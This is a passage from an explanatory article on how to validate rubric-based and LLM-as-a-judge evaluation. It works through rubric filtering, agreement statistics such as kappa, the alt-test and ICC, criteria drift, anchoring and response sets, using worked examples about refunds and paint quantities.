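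For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the third step keeps a rubric $R$ only if

$$\text{judge}(x, R, y^+, y^-) = y^+.$$

Liu and colleagues describe this as removing noisy rubrics. *CDRRM* (2026) includes the same test under the name "Preference-Consistency Constraint".

Other researchers build the labels into the request. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) requests criteria that the preferred answer satisfies "strictly more" than the other. A baseline prompt in *SibylSense* (2026) also instructs the model to avoid criteria that both answers satisfy. That instruction would exclude the link to the return form from the refund rubric, because both replies contain it, so the rubric would not penalise a later reply without the link. A mistake that both answers make is also hard to find this way, since it doesn't distinguish them.

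*Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) compares pairs of answers while a model is training and adds criteria as new differences appear. This can catch habits the model didn't have when developers wrote the first rubric.

Some of the labels in OpenRubrics came from software, not people. For the science and medical questions, two reward models ranked the answers, so the rubrics reflect whatever those models learned from earlier preference labels. For one set of instruction-following tasks, small programs checked whether each answer met the user's requirements. The labels from these programs don't depend on anyone's taste, so a filter that enforces them is much easier to defend.

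### A correct criterion discarded as noise

An invented example shows what the filter can do when a label is wrong. A user wants to put two coats of paint on the walls of a room 4 metres by 5 metres, with a ceiling 2.5 metres high. A litre of paint covers 10 square metres. Without subtracting doors and windows, he has 45 square metres of wall to paint twice, so he needs 9 litres.

Answer A tells him to buy 4.5 litres, because it allows for only one coat. It also explains how to prepare the walls and sets out the job in steps. Answer B gives the calculation and the correct figure, and nothing else. The raters prefer A because it seems more thorough, and none of them checks the arithmetic. A language model then proposes four criteria:

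| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to prepare the walls | Yes | No |
| Sets out the job in steps | Yes | No |
| Says which tools to buy | Yes | No |
| Allows for both coats in the calculation | No | Yes |

When the judge uses this rubric to compare the answers, it treats the fourth criterion as decisive and picks B. The label is A, so the filter discards the rubric. If the developer generates another rubric without the fourth criterion, the judge picks A and the filter keeps the rubric. With the prompt from *Support Vector Rubrics*, the model shouldn't propose the fourth criterion, because A doesn't satisfy it more than B does.

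The OpenRubrics filter removes whole rubrics, so the fourth criterion could survive if the judge just counted criteria and A won by three to one, but only because it didn't change the result. With any rubric that passes the filter, the judge preferred the answer with too little paint. The developer can't cite the rubric's agreement with the label as evidence that the label is correct, because he would have discarded the rubric if it had disagreed.

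### When the filter helps

Most labels are right and language models write many bad rubrics, so the filter is defensible if the rubrics and the labels tend to be wrong about different pairs.

Suppose raters chose the worse answer in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and a model writes rubrics for two judges. For the first judge, it writes them without seeing the raters' labels, and that judge picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time, whatever the raters chose. For the second, it writes them to explain the labels, and that judge picks the answer the raters preferred 90 per cent of the time, even when it is worse.

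| | Rubrics written without the labels | Rubrics written from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and the label is right | 810 | 810 |
| Kept, and the label is wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Share of kept pairs with a wrong label | 1.2% | 10% |

The filter works very well in the first version but leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged in the second. OpenRubrics is probably closer to the second, because the model is shown which answer won before it writes a rubric. Its filter won't do quite that badly, since the judge still reads both answers and may detect a mistake.

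The discarded rubrics are also worth reading because they aren't all noise, and they can help a developer find labels that may be wrong. In the first version, the filter discards 180 rubrics, and in half of these cases the judge was right and the label was wrong.

### Success on further labels

Liu and colleagues tested their judge on several benchmarks that were not in its training data. It averaged 70.1 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for the best existing judge of similar size, so the rubrics are useful beyond the training pairs.

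But, as in the refund case, further labels may be wrong in the same ways as the training labels. Suppose a judge matches 90 per cent of the test labels, and 90 per cent of those labels pick the better answer. The judge could be right on anything from 80 per cent of pairs, if it differs from the labels only where they are right, to 100 per cent, if it differs only where they are wrong. More labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

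Two of the benchmarks, FollowBench and InfoBench, gave stronger evidence. For these, the researchers used pairs in which one answer met all of the user's stated constraints and the other broke some. The trained judge scored 76.1 and 80.8 per cent, up from 71.3 and 74.3 per cent for the same model without the training. These gains suggest a real improvement at checking explicit requirements, but they are much weaker evidence about the principles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may still reflect biases in the data, particularly where criteria are subjective or depend on culture.

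### Do people write better rubrics than models?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written rubrics with generated ones. They took 1,147 pairs of answers and their labels from existing preference datasets, and do not report relabelling the pairs. They chose hard cases, including pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident in tone.

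Nine annotators then wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instructions alone, without seeing the answers. Two people drafted each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only criteria on which there was consensus. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two other people and a Gemini model chose the better answer using each kind of rubric:

| Who chose | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
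|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

These figures measure agreement with the original labels, so the comparison assumes that the labels are right. That assumption is riskier for hard cases, because researchers who look for pairs in which the rejected answer seems better will also find pairs in which it *is* better and the earlier raters made a mistake. A good generated rubric would lose marks for judging those pairs correctly.

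The 92 per cent figure is some reassurance that the labels are mostly right. The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so if many labels were wrong, the rubrics should have conflicted with them more often. Still, the annotators and the earlier raters may share ideas about what makes a good answer. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often people matched the labels without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the human-written rubrics helped.

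If the labels are roughly right, a gap of about 30 points is much too large to be luck, even with only 100 pairs. The gap also appears in the full dataset, where Gemini 3 Flash matched 85.3 per cent of the labels with human-written rubrics and 58.0 per cent with its own, hardly better than its 56.4 per cent without a rubric.

Part of the gap concerns policy. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash matched 91.3 per cent of labels with human-written rubrics and only 25.3 per cent with its own. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the human-written rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one rewards doing what the user asked. The user's instruction usually doesn't include a rule about what to refuse, so the annotators must have supplied it themselves. A fairer comparison would give the model the same policy before asking it for a rubric.

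Other cases depend on what "helpful" means. One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the generated one checks the arithmetic at an assumed rate. The answer labelled as better asks for the rate. Some users would probably prefer a worked example at 3 per cent, as long as the answer stated the assumption clearly.

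Zhang and colleagues also report that 54 to 76 per cent of the criteria from five generators were "hallucinated", meaning that they matched none of the human-written ones. These rates sound worse than they are, because most human-written rubrics have only four to six criteria. A generator that wrote 15 criteria, five of which matched the five human ones, would have a hallucination rate of 67 per cent. When the researchers had a model rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9 per cent of the generated criteria in the lowest category, compared with 10.1 per cent of the human ones. More worryingly, the generators recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human-written criteria.

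Researchers use RubricBench to compare newer rubric generators, and how they handle near-ties can affect the results. *Rubricon* counts only comparisons where the two answers' rubric scores differ by more than 0.10. That leaves 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons for its own method and 2,133 for OpenRubrics. The paper therefore evaluates each method on a different set of comparisons and doesn't penalize a rubric for failing to separate two answers.

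### Criteria that change while people grade

RubricBench's annotators wrote their criteria before seeing any answers, so they could not fit the criteria to a favourite. But people often don't know what they want until they have seen some answers. Shreya Shankar and colleagues found this in 2024 when they studied developers grading language model outputs. Grading required criteria, but it also helped the developers work out what their criteria were. The researchers called the resulting changes *criteria drift*.

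Suppose the shop's support manager grades 100 replies. At the fortieth, she realises that several replies have ignored the warehouse deadline, and she adds a criterion for it. Unless she regrades the first 39, her grades will follow two standards. A judge that applies the deadline criterion throughout will appear to make mistakes on the early replies.

The new criterion is an improvement that she can defend by citing the shop's policy. But her criteria may also drift for worse reasons. If nearly every reply opens with an apology, she may mark down the few that don't, only because she has got used to apologies. Either change could feel to her like discovering what she had wanted all along.

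This is the mutual adjustment of rules and cases that Goodman and Rawls defended, and it has the same weakness. The manager can partly address this weakness by writing down a reason for each change, finalizing the criteria, and then regrading all the replies in random order. The reasons let a colleague separate changes based on policy or facts from those based on familiarity. She should also set some replies aside until the criteria are final; otherwise she will be testing the rubric on the replies that shaped it.

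### Which criteria and wordings produce disagreement

Automated judges seem to disagree more on criteria that require more interpretation. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 expert-written criteria to the work of three AI research systems. The two judges disagreed on 27.9 per cent of verdicts about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing items or going into depth. The comparison is rough because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword, and a criterion could belong to several categories.

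They also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations with six separate criteria. On response length, the judge identified 70 per cent of the answers labelled too short but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. However, the labels came from a language model, and a second round of annotation on 50 conversations agreed with them imperfectly (average kappa 0.69), so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

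In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics they gave to two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the judges' scores with existing human scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

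For school essays, it usually helped to add background information and three scored examples and to ask about each criterion separately. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.439 when it was asked about all the criteria at once to 0.554 with these changes. But when Llama already judged each criterion separately, adding the background information and examples lowered its tau on word choice from 0.547 to 0.507.

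Breaking an overall judgement into parts didn't reliably help either. On a test of how well answers follow instructions, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 with one overall score. It fell to 0.464 when the judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions one at a time, and to 0.167 when it answered them all together, because the judge said "yes" too readily. Huynh and colleagues suggest that giving every question equal weight when combining the answers may be partly to blame.

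The human raters had used the original rubrics, and only the judges received the edited versions. The three example essays also came with human scores. So a higher tau shows that the edits brought the judges closer to scores people had already given, which is calibration in the sense used here. It doesn't show that the new wording describes good writing better.

Another result suggests that the judges sometimes paid too little attention to the rubric. For one set of essays, the overall rubric tells raters to ignore spelling and grammar mistakes, while the detailed rubric includes a score for them. The tau between human scores under the two rubrics was 0.591, but for GPT-4o it was at least 0.750. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally mean that the model gave its general impression both times. Different people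 used the two rubrics, which would also lower the human figure.

The judges did best where people agreed. GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 when all three human raters gave an answer the same overall score for following instructions, 0.559 when two agreed, and 0.220 when none did. Rewriting only the judge's rubric can't raise tau much in the last group, because the raters have no shared score for the judge to match.

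### Auditing a rubric line by line

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read them and object. Anyone who knows the shop's policy can see that the refund rubric has no line about the deadline and ask for one. A reward model that gives answer A a score of 2.3 doesn't list any criteria for people to check. Borgohain and Mariathas could look for the causes of physicians' disagreement because HealthBench recorded a verdict on every criterion.

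Explicit criteria can also help a judge notice something it would otherwise miss. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics chose a longer answer because they found it more vivid or detailed. The judge whose rubric listed the length limit as a separate criterion chose the answer that kept to it.

However, auditing every criterion can become impractical. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the generator produced 75,251 criteria for 5,651 research questions. At a minute each, a reviewer would need more than 1,250 hours to read them. Reading a random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the share of bad criteria to within about six percentage points.

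Missing criteria are harder to find because the reviewer has to think of them herself. It helps to write down what a good answer needs before looking at the generated rubric. For the paint question, she would work out the 9 litres first and check whether any criterion would catch an answer of 4.5 litres.

She also needs to read some of the judge's verdicts, since a judge may fail to follow a sound rubric. In one RubricBench case, the human-written rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that answer B failed this requirement but chose B anyway because it explained the problem better.

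## What agreement with human labels shows about a judge

Developers usually have a language model apply their rubric, and they need evidence that its verdicts are good. Most fit this judge to some human labels and then count how often its verdicts match other human labels.

### Fitting a judge to labels

With thousands of labelled pairs, a developer can train the judge directly, either as a reward model or as a language model that writes "A" or "B" as the raters did. With only a few dozen labels, she can put some of them in the judge's prompt as examples, often cases where a person corrected an earlier verdict. She can also reword the instructions until agreement rises, as the developer in the refund case did. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a method that leaves the judge unchanged and fits a statistical model of the gap between its ratings and people's.

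Giving a judge a few labelled examples can greatly raise or lower its agreement with human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave several judges four randomly chosen items, each with the raters' majority label. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's and people's ratings of summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.60. But on a task about emotional support for queer teenagers, adding four examples lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the majority from 65 to 55 per cent.

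Choosing the best of several prompts can also overstate a judge's agreement with people, because the chosen prompt may have done well partly by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 50 labelled pairs, and each prompt would match people 80 per cent of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would match on about 90 per cent of those pairs. The real inflation is smaller, since versions of one prompt make many of the same errors. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sensibly advises developers to tune a judge on labels that they won't use again.

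### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for automated judges. People and GPT-4 were shown pairs of chatbot answers and asked to choose the better one in each pair. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 per cent of votes, while people agreed with one another on 81 per cent.

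Many researchers still validate judges this way. The judge in *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, agreed with people on 82.6 per cent of verdicts, while people agreed with each other on 79.3 per cent. The researchers call the judge statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car descriptions, makes a similar comparison and the same modest claim. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, goes a little further by treating agreement between people as a ceiling and describing a judge that reaches it as "performing at human level".

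A judge can exceed this ceiling without any special insight. Suppose that on every pair, each rater independently takes the majority view with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both take it or neither does, so they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A judge that always predicts the majority view agrees with a random rater with probability $p$. If $p = 0.9$, two raters agree with each other 82 per cent of the time, while the judge agrees with each of them 90 per cent of the time. The judge's agreement is higher because its labels lack the raters' individual quirks, not because it has information they don't.

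These figures are close to those of Zheng and colleagues. For two people to agree 81 per cent of the time, $p$ would have to be about 0.89, so a judge that always predicted the majority would score about 89 per cent. In practice, people split more evenly on some pairs than on others. In the extreme case where they are unanimous on 62 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they still agree 81 per cent of the time, but nobody could predict their votes more than 81 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of the majority would therefore score between 81 and 89 per cent, and GPT-4's 85 per cent is inside that range. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned what people typically prefer, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was a better judge than they were.

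### Agreement by luck

Percent agreement depends on how common each label is. If raters mark 95 per cent of answers as safe, a judge that marks every answer as safe agrees with them 95 per cent of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, the set of expert votes from the 2023 study. The judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 per cent of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

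Chance can't explain the whole gap. If raters pick the first and second answers equally often, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of $(0.85 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.70$. For kappa to fall to 0.48, the judge and the raters would have to agree by chance about 71 per cent of the time, which would happen if both picked the first answer roughly five times in six. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced, and balanced labels make chance agreement less common.

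The more likely explanation is that the two measures cover different pairs. The agreement figures leave out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, and judges probably handle ties badly. Ties also affect how often people agree. In a sample of MT-Bench where "tie" counted as a third answer, Calderon and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time. A developer who reports both measures should calculate them on the same items.

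### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures comes with a pass mark. Calderon and colleagues therefore designed a test, the *alt-test*, that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works like this:

1. Leave out one rater, $j$. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as rater $j$.
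2. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which rater $j$ did at least as well as the judge. A draw counts towards both.
3. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, allow it a handicap $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the raters are crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether $\rho_j^f$ is significantly higher than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The test statistic is

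$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A strongly negative value means that the judge beats rater $j$.

5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The alt-test is stricter than comparing rates of agreement. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68 per cent of the MT-Bench items, slightly more than the 66 per cent on which two experts agreed, but it didn't beat any of the three experts under the alt-test. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench or on the summary ratings without examples in the prompt, though almost all passed on four of the other eight datasets.

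But the alt-test measures closeness to the other raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose between fixed answers, the best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority vote. In the refund case, two raters chose A, and the third, the only one who noticed the deadline, chose B. When the third rater is left out, a judge that picks A agrees with both of the others, while she agrees with neither, so the judge scores higher than she does on that item.

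The alt-test also requires the same raters to label every item, which is rare when hundreds of people each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. They draw a random sample of items and a few human labels for each, replace one label per item with the judge's, and check whether agreement within the panel falls. They repeat this many times with fresh samples. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the replacement, both corrected for chance, the judge passes at the default setting if

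$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

in at least 95 per cent of the samples. (For larger panels, they shrink the margin, since one label has less effect.) If people agree at 0.6, for example, the judge may lower agreement to 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting techniques for each combination. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

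When people hardly agree with each other, the margin can allow a judge that answers at random to pass. If such a judge replaces one of three raters, two of the three pairings agree only by chance, so agreement falls by about two-thirds of $R_h$. This drop is smaller than the margin whenever $R_h$ is below about 0.13, and with enough items the random judge would then pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement among people is at least 0.2, which avoids this problem.

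### When the raters and the judge share a mistake

Suppose three raters compare 100 pairs of answers and always pick the longer one. The longer answer is the sound one in 70 of the pairs. A developer tests three judges against their labels:

| Judge | Agrees with the raters | Picks the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 70% |
| Always picks the sound answer | 70% | 100% |
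| Copies the raters but switches to the other answer on a random 30% of pairs | 70% | 58% |

The developer sees only the middle column, so she accepts the first judge and rejects the second, even though the second never makes a mistake. She also can't tell the second judge from the third, which is the worst of the three.

The other statistics don't help. If the longer answer comes first in half of the pairs, the kappas are 1, 0.4 and 0.4. In the alt-test, the judge that always picks the sound answer draws with each rater on 70 pairs and loses on 30, so $\rho_j^f = 0.7$ and $\rho_j^h = 1$. It fails because this gap is larger than even the handicap for experts. The judge that picks the longer answer draws with every rater on every pair, so it passes because of the handicap.

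Omar and colleagues checked their test in a simulation where each item had a true label, which the simulated people saw with some random noise. The test was more reliable than the alt-test at accepting judges that were less noisy than the people and rejecting noisier ones. But random noise tends to cancel out across raters, unlike a habit they all share.

Real raters don't share every mistake, and length may no longer be the best example. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one way of asking for a comparison.

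They also found that agreement with people's preferences can hide large differences between judges. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1 per cent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8 per cent. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66.4 per cent and Opus 95.6 per cent. Part of the difference must come from the subject matter, because JudgeBench has a lot of mathematics and code.

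High overall agreement can also hide a judge's failure on the few items whose labels are wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this with BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be acceptable. Native speakers didn't support the intended label on 5.5 per cent of the pairs, so a checker that approved every pair would have been right 94.5 per cent of the time without detecting any of the unsupported ones. Models that had to pick the acceptable sentence nearly always agreed with the intended label, and detected only 9 to 20 per cent of the unsupported pairs. A single native speaker detected 47 per cent.

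### Correlation

When people and judges give scores, researchers usually report a correlation. If $h_i$ is the human score for answer $i$ and $g_i$ is the judge's, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks.

A constant difference between the two sets of scores doesn't affect their correlation. If people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. The judge's scores are fine for ranking the answers, but not for deciding which ones people would score at least 5.

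Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the *intraclass correlation* instead, which does penalise such differences. For $n$ answers with one human and one judge score each, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + MS_E + \frac{2}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}.$$

Here $MS_I$ measures how much the answers differ from one another, $MS_R$ how far apart the average human and judge scores are, and $MS_E$ the remaining variation. In the example, these are 5, 10 and 0, so the ICC is 5/9, or about 0.56.

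Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average scores within each group were highly reliable on every scale. But the two groups agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale and least on the 0-to-10 scale, although everyone could give fractional scores on all three. A developer who validates a judge on one scale should not assume that the result holds on another.

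Correlation also depends on how much the scores vary. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), people and three models scored whether two database entries described the same thing. Overall, the models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with the human scores. Among matching pairs, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41, in a test where the prompts also told the models which entries matched. This doesn't necessarily mean the models judged those pairs badly, because people had given nearly all of them high scores, leaving little variation to predict. The high overall correlation mostly shows that the models could tell matches from non-matches.

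### Correcting a correlation for noisy raters

Noise lowers correlations, so a judge may look worse than it is because the raters are inconsistent. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. If $R_h$ and $R_g$ are now the reliabilities of the human and judge scores, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_h R_g},$$

so dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of what it would be without noise. Statisticians call the effect *attenuation*.

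In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the political stance of 200 answers. The correlation averaged 0.77 between two people and 0.79 between two models, and it was 0.85 between the people's median and the models' median. If we treat the medians as averages of three ratings, their reliabilities are about 0.91 and 0.92, and the correlation corrected for unreliability is $0.85/\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.92}$, or about 0.93.

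The correction assumes that errors are independent, both among the raters and between the raters and the judges. Suppose that every rater and judge scores an answer by adding its soundness and its length, plus some personal noise, and that soundness and length are uncorrelated and vary equally. The correction removes the noise and gives a correlation of 1 between people and judges, since both are scoring the same sum. But the correlation between that sum and soundness is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The formula treats the shared preference for length as part of the true score, so a developer who uses it may become more confident in a judge because the judge shares the raters' preference for length.

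### Judges that are consistent but disagree with people

A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of its quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small, locally run models by having them score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 per cent. Yet their correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama's scores also averaged 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

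The study's human scores are unusually consistent. The average correlation between two raters was 0.97, while in the four rating tasks that Calderon and colleagues examined it ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. Tiwari takes this as a sign that the human scores are trustworthy, but agreement that high could also mean that raters copied each other or that the distinctions were very easy, and both possibilities are worth ruling out first. Both judges are also old and small, so their correlations with the human scores are weak evidence about current models.

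Norman and colleagues found a similar fault in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both nearly always repeated their verdicts, but they favoured answers because of their position in the prompt. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first position half the time. Qwen's share differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5.

### Clinicians and judges in Rwanda

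Overall agreement can hide differences between criteria, which matter in medicine. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Williams, Rutunda and colleagues asked six clinicians and five models to evaluate answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh.

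Williams and colleagues then combined judges into juries, hoping that lenient and harsh models would balance each other. This brought agreement on just one more criterion. A jury can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but if all the models misunderstand a criterion in the same way, adding more of them won't help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that correlated errors can reduce a large panel to a few effective votes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number as $n/(1 + (n-1)c)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $c$ is the correlation between their errors. With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about three.

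Neither agreement nor disagreement with the clinicians proves whether the judges were right. Williams and colleagues describe human assessment as inconsistent. But the clinicians are trained to recognise dangerous advice, so a hospital would need a good reason to trust a model's judgement over theirs.

### When several ratings are defensible

Some items have more than one reasonable rating, and forcing raters to choose just one can make a good judge score badly. For example, 40 per cent of raters might consider a sarcastic comment toxic, 20 per cent might consider it harmless, and the other 40 per cent might think either label is defensible. If everyone in the last group has to choose one label and picks "harmless", the majority label will be "harmless", by 60 to 40. Suppose a judge's ratings split the same way when it can give both labels, but it picks "toxic" whenever it has to choose between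 them. It would then call the comment toxic 80 per cent of the time. The validation test would count the judge as wrong on this item, even though its ratings match the raters' when both labels are allowed.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine which ratings people would have accepted. They recommend asking raters for a *response set* of every rating they consider reasonable. A developer can then compare how often people and the judge include each option. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option, with clear instructions to choose it when both ratings are reasonable.

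Guerdan and colleagues chose judges by the usual agreement measures and by response sets, then compared how well those judges did at tasks such as filtering out toxic answers. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that the judges chosen by the usual methods performed as much as 31 per cent worse. On one toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but second from last with forced choices.

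The 31 per cent is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about how raters choose between ratings they find equally reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers generated response sets from a model of how raters make these choices, and repeated the analysis for a range of possible habits. When the generated response sets were nearly the same as the forced choices, the best of the usual measures did almost as well. Researchers would have to collect response sets from people to find out how often the large losses occur.

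Response sets address the third rater's complaint in the refund case, since the other two raters could have accepted both A and B. But if no rater notices a deadline, response sets can't reveal it.

### Reviewing a judge's verdict before forming one's own

Many teams save time by showing people the judge's score and asking whether they agree, instead of having them label the answers independently. This can lead to *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25 per cent, and when it stopped at 65, it was 45 per cent. A judge's score is more persuasive than a number on a wheel, particularly when it comes with a fluent explanation.

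Suppose a rater working alone would agree with the judge on 70 per cent of answers. If she sees the judge's verdict first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, her agreement rises to 85 per cent, even though the judge is the same.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, shows how much agreement can rise when annotators reconsider their disagreements with a judge. At first, a majority of the human annotators agreed with the judge on 79 per cent of items. The annotators then read the judge's label and reasons for the items on which they had disagreed, and decided whether the label was acceptable. They accepted it in about six out of seven cases, which raised agreement to 97 per cent.

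Some of these changes may well be improvements, because a good explanation can point to something that an annotator missed. But the design can't show whether annotators were persuaded by good reasons or simply deferred. They reviewed only the disputed items, so agreement could hardly fall. They were also deciding whether a label was acceptable, which is an easier standard than whether they would have chosen it themselves. The researchers warn against treating the 97 per cent as an independent measure of agreement. They could have estimated the amount of deference by showing some annotators an equally fluent argument for the opposite label.

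Anchoring may also affect comparisons that look independent. The annotators in *MSI-Bench* saw the textual evidence the judge had used, though apparently not its verdict. This probably raised their agreement with the judge and with one another. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, a study of meeting summaries, was more careful. Its annotators didn't see the judge's labels, worked without conferring, and wrote a one-line reason for every verdict. Under those conditions, the judge reached the level of human agreement on whether summaries were complete, but fell short on whether they were concise and faithful to the meeting.

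A team that needs to save time by having people review the judge's verdicts can still have them label a random share of the items before seeing the verdict. The difference between that share and the rest in how often people agree with the judge gives a rough estimate of how much its verdicts influence them.

### When preference is the right standard

Defenders of human labels can argue that much of this criticism assumes a hidden truth behind the labels. Omar and colleagues write that there is no ground truth for the quality of a chatbot's answers, and that "human judgment defines the correct label".

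For some claims, agreement with human labels is enough to show that a judge is valid. If the shop wants to know only which reply its customers prefer, their choices are what it wants to measure, not indirect evidence of some other quality. A judge that predicts those choices well on new pairs of replies is valid for that purpose, and the validation isn't circular. The same is true of which joke people find funnier or which voice they would rather listen to. In these cases, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice deserves its high score, even if it relies only on the length of the answer.

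The shop still has to ask the right people at the right time. Three hired raters may not share its customers' tastes. A customer who likes reply A today may prefer reply B next month, after her parcel arrives on day 32 and the shop refuses the refund. Both preferences are real, but a judge that predicts the first may be useless for predicting the second.

The defence also supports less than developers often claim for their judges. Users may prefer a medical answer that is wrong, and correctly predicting that preference doesn't show that the answer is safe. If the shop then announces that its new model handles refunds better, that claim is no longer about which reply customers like.

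A developer can often find out which sort of label she has by telling the rater something he missed. If he chose A but says he should have chosen B once he learns about the deadline, he was trying to judge whether the reply would help the customer and made a mistake. If he still laughs at a joke after learning that it is fifty years old, his label reported his reaction and wasn't a judgment that could be mistaken.

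## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human labels

Developers often need only one figure from a judge, such as the share of a model's answers that are good enough. Even a judge that makes many errors can help them estimate it if they have people label a small sample of the answers, measure how the judge's verdicts differ from those labels, and correct the judge's average for the difference.

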